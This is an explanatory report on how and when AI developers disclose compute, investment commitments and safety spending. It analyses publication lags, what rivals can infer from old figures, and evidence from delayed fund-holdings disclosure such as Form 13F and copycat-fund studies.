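# Delayed disclosure of compute, investment and safety spending by AI developers

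## What AI developers reveal about compute, investment and safety spending, and how delay is measured

Delayed disclosure means publishing a figure only after a set time has passed since the period it describes. Regulators, investors and researchers want to see figures from developers of advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on how much computing capacity they have, what they have promised to spend, how they divide their capacity between uses, and how much goes to safety work. Developers object that publishing these figures carries a proprietary cost, meaning the loss a company suffers when competitors, suppliers or customers act on what it discloses. Delay is a possible compromise because the public still gets the figures, but rivals get them later than they would with immediate disclosure.

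The central question is whether delaying disclosure protects the developer more than it harms everyone else, who must work with old numbers in the meantime. Answering it requires defining "compute", "investment" and "safety spending", because each can mean several things.

### Compute and its units

Compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train, study and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), housed by the thousand in data centres. A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour, so 1,000 chips running for a day deliver 24,000 chip-hours. Because some chips are much faster than others, analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. They can also count the arithmetic operations the chips perform.

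Training produces a model by using chips to adjust its internal numbers repeatedly until its outputs improve. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question. Research and development (R&D) covers the experiments and tests around training, and usually training too. These categories overlap. For example, when an engineer at an AI company asks the company's own model to write code, the chips are running inference for R&D.

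Reports can give the size of a compute purchase in chips, dollars or electrical power. Associated Press' *Anthropic inks multibillion-dollar deal with Google for AI chips* (2025) described one contract in all three: up to 1 million chips, "tens of billions of dollars" and well over a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. A reader who knows only one of these figures can only estimate the other two, because different chips do different amounts of computing with the same electricity, and the price depends on the terms of the contract as well as the hardware.

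### Four kinds of figure

Compute holdings are the capacity a developer owns, leases or has contracted at a given date. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in January 2026 that the company had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity in 2025, up from 0.6 in 2024, according to Reuters' *OpenAI CFO says annualised revenue crosses US$20 billion in 2025* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster* adds a figure of 0.2 gigawatts for 2023. OpenAI has also announced that it reached a goal of 10 gigawatts in the United States, and The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that it had contracted three of those ten in the previous 90 days. The 10 gigawatts include contracted capacity, which can be far larger than running capacity, so they are not directly comparable with the 1.9 gigawatts for 2025.

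Investment figures should also be separated into commitments and plans. A purchase commitment is a contractual duty to pay for future capacity, often whether or not the buyer uses it. For example, Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon's cloud division by April 2036 and pay the difference if it falls short, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*, which cites the company's prospectus. A spending plan is not binding and can change quickly. OpenAI gave investors a compute target of $600 billion in February 2026 and raised it to $856 billion in its July presentation, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026).

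Compute allocation is the division of a developer's compute between serving customers, R&D, safety work and idle time. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion. Serving customers accounted for $2.38 billion of this, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and internal use. Anthropic gave no matching breakdown in chips or gigawatts.

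The safety share is the part of a stated total, which may be compute, staff or money, that a developer counts as safety work. Readers can learn little from it unless they know the total. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reported that Anthropic put its share at 6% of the compute it used for AI R&D in the week of 13–20 July 2026. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, a Bloomberg story, described the same measurement as a share of the company's "computing resources", which a reader could easily take to mean all of its compute. If R&D uses two thirds of a developer's compute, 6% of R&D compute is 4% of the whole.

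### Why the same compute gives different totals

Even when the unit and the total are settled, someone has to decide which work to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) treats this as a problem of loopholes. Developers gain from a low count because several laws and policies impose duties on them once a model's cost or compute passes a threshold. A 2025 US export framework, for example, set the threshold at 10^26 operations.

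The narrowest count includes only the final training run. A wider one adds abandoned runs, the preparation of training data, and the training of any "teacher" model whose outputs the new model learned from. Casper and colleagues give the example of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct development costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, the more powerful model that served as its teacher. Casper and colleagues want developers to count everything a project spent, and they criticise the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for guidelines that would exclude discarded branches and repeated computations.

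A developer can honestly report very different costs for the same model, depending on which work it counts. IBM put the cost of one of its Granite models at $10 million, of which $2 million went on the final pre-training run. The rest went on data processing, searches for good settings, and later training and its experiments.

A developer can also rank low on spending but high on compute, or the reverse, because machine-generated training text is cheap but takes a lot of computing, while text written by people is expensive and takes none. Casper and colleagues therefore want separate thresholds for spending and compute, along with itemised reports that an auditor can check.

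One of their recommendations would let developers leave out work whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, such as testing a model for national security dangers, so that developers are not penalized for caution when a threshold is applied. This is sensible for a threshold, but a total that omits safety work cannot be used to calculate the share spent on safety. To report that share as well, a developer would need to keep two sets of accounts, or at least one set that lists the safety items separately.

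Classifying work as safety or capability research is also difficult, because much research makes a model both safer and more capable. When compute served both aims equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, Soni (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Another developer could reasonably count it as safety work and publish a higher safety share for the same activity. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every workload in a database, with its chip-hours, chip type and purpose, and build public figures from the log. Their method still requires judgements, before any figures are published, about how to weight different types of chip and which work counts as advancing capabilities.

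### How little was public by the end of 2025

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly project by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI developers on what they publish about their main models, using 100 indicators worth one point each. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies and found an average of about 40, compared with 58 the year before. The team's own summary, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), lists training compute among four topics on which the whole industry is opaque.

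The fall from 58 to 40 does not compare like with like, because the team replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, tightened others and kept only nine unchanged. It also added four companies, all of which ranked in the bottom half. Individual cases give firmer evidence of reduced disclosure. For example, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the training compute of its model in 2024 (6 × 10^23 operations) but not in 2025.

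Companies satisfied an average of 26% of the nine indicators on compute, which include the amount used for the final training run, the amount including R&D, the hardware, the energy used and the division of compute between teams. OpenAI and Anthropic satisfied none, and Google, Amazon and xAI satisfied one each. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed how much compute their models used including R&D. Wan and colleagues note that the developers whose models probably used the most compute disclose the least about it.

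They suggest that developers may regard compute as a "core competitive differentiator" and deliberately withhold information about it. Because scores on compute range from 0% to 100%, they conclude that openness is largely a matter of choice. But IBM's disclosed model cost $10 million and Writer's about $7–8 million, so these companies' openness is weak evidence about what a developer would lose by revealing a budget of billions.

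The Index also leaves out much of what outsiders now ask for. Its indicators cover how a single model is made, so none covers a company's total compute capacity or purchase commitments. Safety work could appear only in the answer about how teams divide compute.

The law did little to fill the gap. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private companies in 2025. According to dornamoini's *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars*, a private company in the United States must start publishing accounts once it has $10 million in assets and either 2,000 registered shareholders or 500 who are not accredited investors (broadly, people below the regulator's tests of wealth or expertise). Most shares held by employees do not count. A company can therefore grow very large with money from a few big investors without having to publish accounts.

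### How to measure delay

The reference period is the date or stretch of time that a figure describes. The publication lag is the time from the end of the reference period to the figure's publication. The reporting interval is the time between consecutive scheduled reports. The age of a figure is the time from the end of its reference period to when someone uses it.

Anthropic published its safety share on 17 September 2026 for a reference period that ended on 20 July, a lag of 59 days. The figure's age keeps growing after publication, so anyone who relied on it on 31 December would be using a number 164 days old.

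The reporting interval matters as much as the lag between the end of a period and publication, though debates about delay tend to concentrate on the lag. If a developer reports quarterly with a 45-day lag, its figures for the quarter ending 30 June come out on 14 August and remain the newest available until 14 November. On 13 November they are 136 days old. In general, with a lag of L and an interval of T, the age of the newest public figure rises from L to almost L + T, then drops back to L, and its average is L + T/2. With fortnightly reports and no lag, the newest figure never reaches 15 days old. Immediate reporting means publication within days of the event or period described.

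| Schedule | Lowest age of newest figure (days) | Highest age (days) | Average age (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly, 45-day lag | 45 | about 136 | about 90 |
| Quarterly, no lag | 0 | about 91 | about 45 |
| Monthly, 45-day lag | 45 | about 75 | about 60 |
| Fortnightly, no lag | 0 | 14 | 7 |

Monthly reports with a 45-day lag have a lower maximum age than quarterly reports with no lag, but they are older on average. Yearly figures get older still before they are replaced. If Friar's figure of 1.9 gigawatts described the end of December 2025, it was 18 days old when she announced it, but without an update it would be more than a year old by January 2027.

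A figure's age matters more when the quantity it measures changes quickly. OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025. If it grew smoothly at that rate, actual capacity would be about 50% above a figure 136 days old, but less than 5% above one 14 days old.

The length of the reference period also adds to the age of the data. A quarterly total covers three months, so on 13 November the figure for April to June includes work from early April, more than seven months earlier.

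### Other ways to protect a figure

A lag differs from developers' other means of protection because the full figure comes out on a date everyone knows beforehand.

Redaction means leaving information out of a published document with no promise to release it later. Anthropic left the total of its spending commitments blank in the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* noted. An amended version later gave the total as $895.4 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. So a redaction can turn out to be a delay, though the October version gave no date for releasing the figure.

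Coarsening a figure means publishing a less exact version of it, which can be done immediately. The "tens of billions of dollars" in the Google contract could mean $20 billion or $90 billion. A percentage hides the size of the total, so a rival cannot work out how many chips Anthropic has from the figure of 6% of R&D compute. An index sets a starting period at 100 and reports only changes from it, which hides the actual amount but reveals the growth rate. Some rivals may find the growth rate more valuable than the amount.

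A developer can also restrict a figure to a chosen audience. OpenAI included its $856 billion plan in a presentation for investors in July 2026, and the public learned of it from the press about two months later, in September, though OpenAI had not scheduled its disclosure. Regulators are another such audience. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

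These methods combine easily. Anthropic's safety share was 59 days late and also coarse, since the company gave a percentage and no chip-hours. Tiered disclosure combines the methods deliberately: a regulator or auditor gets full figures promptly, and the public gets a later or coarser version. Anthropic plans something close to this. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it said it would bring in outside evaluators with about as much access to internal data as its own risk assessment teams have. The evaluators would monitor measures such as compute allocation.

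## What a rival can learn from a compute or spending figure

The argument for delay, as opposed to publishing a figure at once or never, has three premises:

1. Rivals would learn something from the figure that they do not already know.
2. They would act on it, and the developer would lose by what they did.
3. The figure loses its value to rivals faster than it loses its value to the public.

If all three premises hold, a lag protects the developer a great deal and does the public little harm. If rivals already have a good estimate, a lag protects nothing. If they would learn something but couldn't act on it, the developer could publish immediately and lose nothing. If the figure were as useful to rivals after a year as on the first day, a year's wait would harm the public without protecting anyone. The premises can hold for one figure and fail for another, so it matters who the rivals are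 and which figure they want.

### Proprietary cost and bad news

Disclosure theory, a branch of accounting research, starts from the puzzle of why companies withhold figures. If investors know that a company could publish a figure but hasn't, they will suspect that the figure is bad. The company with the best figure therefore publishes it, the next best publishes so that investors don't group it with the companies that stay silent, and so on down to the worst. By this reasoning, almost every company should publish almost everything.

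Robert Verrecchia explained in a 1983 paper why companies withhold some figures. He assumed that disclosure carries a proprietary cost, so a manager publishes only figures good enough to justify that cost. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richardson, 2001) restates the main result: a higher cost raises the threshold a figure must reach before the manager will publish it.

Suppose investors know only that a company is worth between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and that publishing the true value costs the company 10. If every company worth less than x stays silent, investors will value a silent company at x/2, the average for that group. A company worth exactly x does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so x − 10 = x/2, and x is 20. If the cost rises to 30, the threshold rises to 60, and most companies stay silent.

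In lecture slides on Verrecchia's paper, Christina Zhu connects the model with late reporting. Proprietary cost could fall over time, which would lower the threshold. If the cost in the example drops from 30 to 10 after a year, companies worth more than 60 publish at once, those worth between 20 and 60 publish a year late, and the rest never publish. When a developer chooses its own timing, investors can therefore infer from a delay that its news was not among the best. They could not infer this from a fixed lag that applied to every developer.

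Critics object that companies claim commercial harm when they really want to hide bad news. Verrecchia's model gives this objection some support, since the companies that stay silent in it are the ones with the worst figures. The harm from disclosure is real, but it also helps these companies hide bad news, because investors can no longer be sure that a silent company is among the very worst. A developer that is short of chips has both motives, and outsiders cannot tell them apart from its silence.

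The usual definition of proprietary cost covers both the loss when a competitor copies a cheaper way of training models and the loss when a customer leaves after learning that a developer lacks the capacity to serve it. Only the loss from copying is a good reason to delay disclosure, because it takes away part of the reward for inventing the method, while the customer who leaves has only corrected a mistake.

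There is evidence that having to publish detailed costs can discourage innovation, a harm that would justify some confidentiality. Berger's *Breaking it Down* studied companies that could choose whether to break down their cost of sales into its parts. Those with more scope for cost-saving innovations were more likely to withhold the breakdown, and they became more profitable afterwards. In a survey experiment with 1,257 managers of US public companies, respondents indicated that they would invest less in such innovations if they had to publish the breakdown. Managers who dislike disclosure have a reason to answer that way, so the survey is weaker evidence than the companies' behaviour. Because the findings concern detailed costs, they support protecting a breakdown of how a developer uses its chips more than protecting the total.

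### What outsiders can already estimate

A disclosure can harm a developer only if it gives rivals information beyond the estimates they already have. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, has published estimates of five developers' compute at the end of 2025. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the figures in H100-equivalents, including compute used for both research and serving customers, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how they were calculated.

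For OpenAI, Epoch starts from the company's own figure of 1.9 gigawatts. It allows for rounding and for a 10% chance that the figure covers whole buildings, including cooling, rather than just the computing equipment. Epoch then estimates which chips use that power. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia hardware on contracts of several years, so Epoch assumes that each year's new capacity has the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales at about that time, after a delay of up to two quarters for installation. From roughly how much power each type of chip draws in a server (1,275 watts for an H100, 1,833 for the newer GB200) and how fast it computes, Epoch estimates that OpenAI has 1.74 million H100-equivalents. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million.

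Anthropic has published no comparable history of its power capacity, so Epoch relies on an estimate that OpenAI, a rival, gave its investors: 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch warns that this estimate may be biased and uses a range of about 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. It checks the result against a campus in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic, where it estimates that about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips were in place. OpenAI's estimate puts Anthropic's power at about three quarters of its own, which fits poorly with Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025, only 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips, but Epoch cannot tell which.

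Google and Meta own very large fleets of AI chips. Outsiders can estimate the size of these fleets from chip makers' sales, but it is harder to estimate how much of them the companies' AI labs use, because both companies also use the chips for advertising and recommendations, and Google rents many to cloud customers. Epoch estimates that Google's fleet is equivalent to about 5 million H100s, that 69% of it was running, and that Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, used 46% of the running chips. The 46% estimate is based on a statement by Alphabet's finance chief that about half of Google's machine-learning compute served the cloud business, and on a good deal of guesswork. Epoch calls its range for Meta Superintelligence Labs' share of Meta's chips "vibe-sy".

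The table gives Epoch's estimates. The error s is the standard deviation of the estimate's natural logarithm, calculated here from the width of the 90% range. If s is 0.30, the true value has about a two-thirds chance of being between 26% below and 35% above the estimate.

| Developer | Median estimate, end of 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Error s | Main source of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
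| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 0.17 | Which chips the stated gigawatts run |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 0.28 | DeepMind's share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 0.22 | Reliance on OpenAI's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 0.30 | The laboratory's share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 0.07 | How much of a new site was running |

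SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has the narrowest range because its parent, SpaceX, described its chips in detail when it went public, so a rival would learn almost nothing more from a further statement of its total capacity. For Google and Meta, most of the uncertainty is about how they divide their chips rather than how many they have, so a rival would learn far more from the allocation than from the total. Even OpenAI's direct disclosure leaves an error of 0.17.

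Epoch works from public material, and competitors can spend money to find out more. The Information's *How Elon Musk's Supercomputer Freaked Out AI Rivals* describes how employees of a competing data centre company flew over xAI's first data centre in Memphis, photographed the gas turbines that powered it and looked for signs of how xAI cooled its servers. In August 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 119 chillers at xAI's second Memphis site and calculated that they could cool about 200 megawatts of equipment, enough for roughly 110,000 GB200 chips. Epoch now uses the same number of chips for the site's first phase.

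The flight is evidence that competitors were willing to pay for this kind of information. But they wanted engineering details, which a total chip count or spending figure doesn't include, and they got some of them without xAI publishing anything.

Some rivals have even better information because they supply the compute. Epoch AI notes that cloud companies own virtually all the hardware that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Several of these companies also build competing models. Google and SpaceX both rent chips to Anthropic, so each knows exactly how much Anthropic gets from it, but not the total across all suppliers.

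### Who could use the figures, and how

A rival AI laboratory might try to work out when a developer will train its next large model, and how large it will be. If the rival knew how many chips the developer holds and what share it reserves for research, it could estimate an upper limit on the computation used in the next training run. For example, 100,000 H100s, each rated at 1.979 × 10^15 eight-bit operations a second, would perform about 5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days at a third of their rated speed. The rival could then bring forward a release of its own or reserve scarce chips first.

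The ceiling is loose, however. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for training frontier models in late 2024, yet the largest training run it disclosed in 2025 used 32,000. Epoch also found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. To predict a particular run, a competitor would need to know how the developer plans to use individual clusters over the coming months, and could not work that out from its holdings or past allocation. A short delay in disclosure would also remove most of the danger, because a 90-day run under way in the reference period would be over six months later.

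In April 2026 OpenAI sent its investors a memo comparing its 1.9 gigawatts of compute with the 1.4 it attributed to Anthropic. This is the best-documented case of a company using a competitor's compute figure against it, and it did not involve a disclosure by Anthropic. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI forecast that it would have 30 gigawatts by 2030 and that Anthropic would have no more than seven or eight by the end of 2027. OpenAI described Anthropic's caution in buying compute as a misjudgement of demand. Both companies were preparing to go public, so investors' opinion of Anthropic's capacity mattered.

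OpenAI extended the argument to products, writing that "Compute is now a product constraint", as quoted in Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?* Anthropic had just released its Mythos model to selected partners only, giving cybersecurity risk as the reason, and OpenAI cited an analyst who suggested that a compute shortage might have influenced the decision. The Decoder's *OpenAI tells investors its infrastructure gives it an edge over Anthropic* reports that other observers doubted that Anthropic had the capacity to serve so large a model to everyone.

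Secrecy did not protect Anthropic here, because OpenAI chose the number and Anthropic could not correct it without publishing its own. Whether an official figure would have helped or hurt Anthropic depends on its actual compute, which could have been well above or below 1.4 gigawatts. There is also little sign that Anthropic lost customers over the comparison in the period before the memo, when it was already short of compute. Quartz reports that its share of US business spending on AI had risen to 40% while OpenAI's had fallen from 50% to 27%. The episode also shows why outsiders want the figure. They could not check whether Anthropic had held Mythos back for safety or for lack of chips without knowing how many chips it had.

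Customers need a published figure less, because they experience a shortage directly. The Decoder reported that Denise Dresser, OpenAI's revenue chief, told staff that Anthropic's customers were already noticing usage limits and unreliable service. She had an interest in saying so, but Anthropic had suffered outages and ended support for some outside software. A business choosing a supplier for the next three years might still want to see contracted capacity, since today's service is a poor guide to what a developer can provide later. If the business then chooses another supplier, the developer does not have a strong claim to protection from that loss, for the reason given above.

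Chip and cloud suppliers could use disclosed figures to charge a developer more, though this argument rests on incentives and not on a recorded case. A supplier that knows a developer must find 500 megawatts by March and has no other offer can hold out for a high price. Knowing the developer's total holdings would help the supplier little. It would want to know when the developer's existing contracts run out, how much capacity sits idle and what the developer pays elsewhere.

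Prices are particularly easy to use in later negotiations. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips from October 2026. If these are Nvidia Blackwell chips, as Epoch AI presumes, the price is about $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour, compared with the $1.20 to $1.50 that Epoch assumed for Meta's long cloud contracts at the end of 2025. The comparison is rough because the contracts' terms differ, but any other cloud company can make the same calculation before it next negotiates with Google. Buyers can make it too, and a developer that is paying too much would benefit from seeing what others pay. Delaying disclosure protects a price only if the developer's next negotiation takes place before publication.

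A foreign government might use compute figures to judge how far its own developers have fallen behind, or whether export controls on chips are working. This is also an inference, not a documented use. A yearly total would probably add little for a government with its own satellites and intelligence service, since even private analysts can estimate a site's capacity by counting its chillers. The location and design of individual data centres are more sensitive. Delaying their publication is the wrong remedy, because a building stays where it is for decades, and if publishing its location is dangerous now, it will be nearly as dangerous in two years.

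### OpenAI's perplexity figures

OpenAI published the perplexity of its models on 22 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). A competitor would plainly like to have this figure, and OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged the drawback of publishing it. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen, and a lower score is better. It tracks the quality of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes such numbers as data that AI companies usually treat as closely guarded trade secrets.

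In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gave the logarithm of perplexity on a sample of the company's own code. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a recent model that solved open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the recent model's to choosing among 2.1. Pachocki granted that competitors would get "a clearer picture of where we stand". He published anyway because he considered shared safety measures more urgent and wanted developers to agree not to pass certain scores until they could monitor their models better.

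Most competitors cannot compare OpenAI's scores with their own, because developers test on different text and split it into tokens differently. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reported that Microsoft's AI chief made this point. Microsoft was an exception because, with OpenAI's permission, it ran its own model on the same test, using the same tokens, and announced a score of 0.819. Other competitors can see how fast OpenAI has improved but not exactly how far ahead it is. They also learn nothing about its methods, although knowing that further improvement is possible may be valuable.

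Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, called on Anthropic to publish the same measure. He reasoned that such numbers cannot be very commercially sensitive, since OpenAI released its own. Calvin suspects that the unredacted version of a report on Anthropic by the evaluation organisation METR contains the measure.

But Pachocki wrote that other concerns outweighed the harm of publishing, so OpenAI's decision to publish doesn't show that there was none. A company whose scores have recently improved sharply, as OpenAI's had, also gives up less by publishing than one whose scores have stalled. Verrecchia's model would predict this, and OpenAI's openness about its gigawatts, where it was probably also the leader, fits the same pattern. The episode does show that a leading developer judged the harm bearable for a figure closer to its core technology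 than a total of chips or dollars. Anthropic's silence is also hard to interpret, because it had just sold shares to the public, and Mowshowitz notes that securities law makes it risky for a company in that position to release new numbers.

OpenAI published its graph without a lag and included a model more advanced than its released ones that was still in internal use, the point of greatest interest to competitors. A lag would have protected that point but defeated Pachocki's purpose, because developers cannot agree to stop at a score if they learn a year late that one of them has passed it.

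### How much an old figure still reveals

The protection a lag gives depends on how well a rival can estimate the current figure from an old one. In a simple model, the natural logarithm of a developer's capacity grows along a trend that everyone knows, plus independent random deviations with a standard deviation of σ over one year. Using the logarithm makes equal percentage changes count equally. The deviations partly cancel, so over L years their standard deviation is σ√L. A rival with an exact figure from L years ago can add the trend and predict today's level with an error of σ√L.

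Suppose the rival also has an outside estimate of today's level with error s, and that the two errors are independent. The best way to combine two such estimates is to weight each by the inverse of its variance (the square of its error). The variance of the combination is then

1 / (1/s² + 1/(σ²L)).

For illustration, let s be 0.4 and σ be 0.3. The value of s is roughly the error in Epoch's estimates for DeepMind and Meta at the end of 2024.

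| Age of the published figure | Error using the old figure alone | Error using both |
|---|---|---|
| 45 days | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 6 months | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 1 year | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 2 years | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| No figure published | – | 0.40 |

A figure disclosed six months late still cuts the rival's error from 0.40 to 0.19. If the rival's best guess is 1 million H100-equivalents, the two-thirds range narrows from 670,000–1,490,000 to 830,000–1,210,000. Even a figure two years old cuts the error to 0.29. A lag of ordinary length therefore does little to hide a developer's rough size.

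A lag conceals departures from the trend since the reference period better than it conceals the level of capacity, and it conceals them from the public as well as from rivals. Over six months, capacity will typically have moved 0.21 away from its trend. A rival that knows the old level exactly and has its own outside estimate of the new one can reduce its uncertainty about that movement only from 0.21 to 0.19, so it learns almost nothing about whether the developer has recently pulled ahead or run short. A six-month-old figure would therefore be nearly useless to a supplier looking for a buyer in difficulty this quarter, but almost as good as a new one to a laboratory planning its investment for the next three years.

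The better the outside estimates are, the less a rival learns from any disclosure. For Anthropic, where s is 0.22, a six-month-old figure reduces the error to 0.15, and a two-year-old figure reduces it only to 0.20. For SpaceXAI, where s is already 0.07, neither figure makes a visible difference.

The value of σ is a guess, but a plausible one. In 2025 the compute of the five developers in Epoch's data grew by factors of about 3 to 6, and the logarithms of those factors had a standard deviation of about 0.2. Some of that spread comes from errors in the estimates and some from developers being on different trends, so data on five companies in a single year is not enough to determine σ.

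Several of the model's assumptions make an old figure look more useful than it is. Published figures are seldom exact. If a developer gives gigawatts and a rival wants H100-equivalents, the conversion adds an error like the 0.17 in Epoch's estimate for OpenAI, which raises the combined error after six months from 0.19 to 0.22. The rival's outside estimate may also be out of date. Epoch published its estimates for December 2025 in September 2026, and an estimate adds nothing to an exact published figure for the same date. The trend is also uncertain. A rival that expects capacity to triple every year when it is quadrupling will be off by 0.14 after six months and by 0.58 after two years. This error grows in proportion to the lag rather than its square root, so the model is least reliable for long delays.

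Extrapolation fails when a company makes a sudden deal or changes its strategy. In May 2026 Anthropic, whose caution OpenAI had criticised a month earlier, agreed to rent all of SpaceX's first Memphis data centre, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the second. Until then SpaceX had kept its chips for its own laboratory, SpaceXAI. By mid-2026 SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, of which Epoch estimates that about 1.1 million were left for SpaceXAI. That single contract reduced SpaceXAI's compute by 0.24 on the logarithmic scale, compared with the model's typical deviation of 0.09 for a month. A rival extrapolating from SpaceXAI's earlier figures would have overestimated its compute by about a quarter until the deal was reported.

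## Evidence from fund holdings, bond trades and patents

Investment funds, bond dealers and inventors have for years had to disclose information within time limits set by law, and economists have measured some of the effects. The argument for delay assumes that others use disclosed information at the discloser's expense, and that the information loses its value to them as it ages. This evidence bears on both assumptions.

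### Fund holdings and the 45-day rule

Institutions that manage at least $100 million in US-listed shares must report their holdings within 45 days of the end of each quarter on Form 13F, a public filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Arkolith's *How to Read a 13F Filing (Fields, Timing, and Gotchas)* lists the 2026 deadlines as 17 February, 15 May, 14 August and 16 November. The form leaves out cash, bonds and short positions (bets that a price will fall).

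The lag did little harm to the rule's first purpose. *Why Do Institutions Delay Reporting Their Shareholdings?* (Christoffersen, Danesh and Musto, 2018) explains that regulators wanted a historical record for studying the influence of large investors, and such a record can arrive late. Companies later wanted the filings for a more urgent purpose, finding out who their shareholders were before an important vote. In February 2013 the operator of the New York Stock Exchange and two professional associations asked the SEC to cut the lag to two days. *Rulemaking Petition Seeks Shorter Period for Reporting Form 13F Holdings* (Lumb, 2013) reports their argument that the deadline was over 30 years old and took no account of better technology and record-keeping.

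The Investment Company Institute, which represents funds, replied that the lag protected its members from two kinds of trader. A copycat buys the shares a fund has disclosed and so benefits from the fund's research without paying for it. A front-runner works out what the fund will buy next and buys it first, so that the fund pays more. The 45-day limit is still in force, and researchers have looked for evidence of both dangers.

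### Copying a portfolio two months late

Frank, Poterba and colleagues (2004) tested in *Copycat Funds* whether copying a fund's disclosed holdings is profitable. They used shareholder reports rather than Form 13F. US mutual funds then had to send these reports within 60 days of the end of each half-year. For each fund, the researchers constructed a hypothetical copycat that bought the holdings in the latest report every six months and kept them until the next report. The copycat's information was two months old when it bought and eight months old by the end of each cycle.

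The first sample had 20 large, high-fee funds, which made 188 disclosures between 1992 and 1999. The second had 100 of the largest funds that invested mainly in shares, with almost 850 disclosures. Frank and colleagues assumed that a copycat fund would charge investors 0.20% a year, like a cheap index fund. The real funds charged an average of 1.44% in the first sample and 0.91% in the second.

| Return over six months | High-fee funds | Broader sample |
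|---|---|---|
| Real fund, before expenses | 8.94% | 8.99% |
| Copycat, before expenses | 8.52% | 8.86% |
| Real fund's lead before expenses (percentage points) | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Copycat's lead after expenses (percentage points) | 0.24 | 0.25 |

On a $10,000 investment, a high-fee fund earned $42 more than its copycat before expenses and $24 less after expenses. Only the $42 difference is statistically significant, and only barely. In the broader sample, the copycats' lead after expenses is significant, but not after Frank and colleagues adjust for how strongly each portfolio moved with the market.

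The monthly results show roughly how fast the information lost its value. In each of the first three months after disclosure, the high-fee funds beat their copycats by only 0.05 or 0.06 percentage points before expenses. In the sixth month, when the copied holdings were seven to eight months old, the lead was 0.19 points, the only statistically significant monthly gap in that sample. A copycat therefore lost very little by being two to five months late. Frank and colleagues also tested copycats that updated their holdings only once a year. These had a larger advantage after expenses, mainly because the real funds' higher fees had longer to add up.

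Frank and colleagues' results cannot distinguish between a 60-day lag that failed to protect valuable research and research that had no value to protect. If a manager's research is worthless, a copy of the portfolio will do about as well as the original, however late it is. Frank and colleagues cite many studies in which most actively managed funds did worse than the market after expenses, which makes this explanation plausible for at least some of the funds.

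The imaginary copycats also had some advantages over real ones. They bought at listed prices, their buying never pushed prices up, and the funds they copied had little reason to disguise their holdings. Later findings on whether copying works are mixed. Christoffersen and colleagues' review of this research cites one paper that supports Frank and colleagues' findings and another that found the lag made copying unprofitable.

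Funds' behaviour suggests that many could accept a shorter lag for some of their holdings. Of 57 fund companies that answered a survey by the Investment Company Institute, 55 published their largest positions, usually the top ten, more often than the law required. They typically did so after 15 or 30 days. Frank and colleagues point out that a fund could do this and still build up new positions unobserved, since a new position is seldom among the largest at first.

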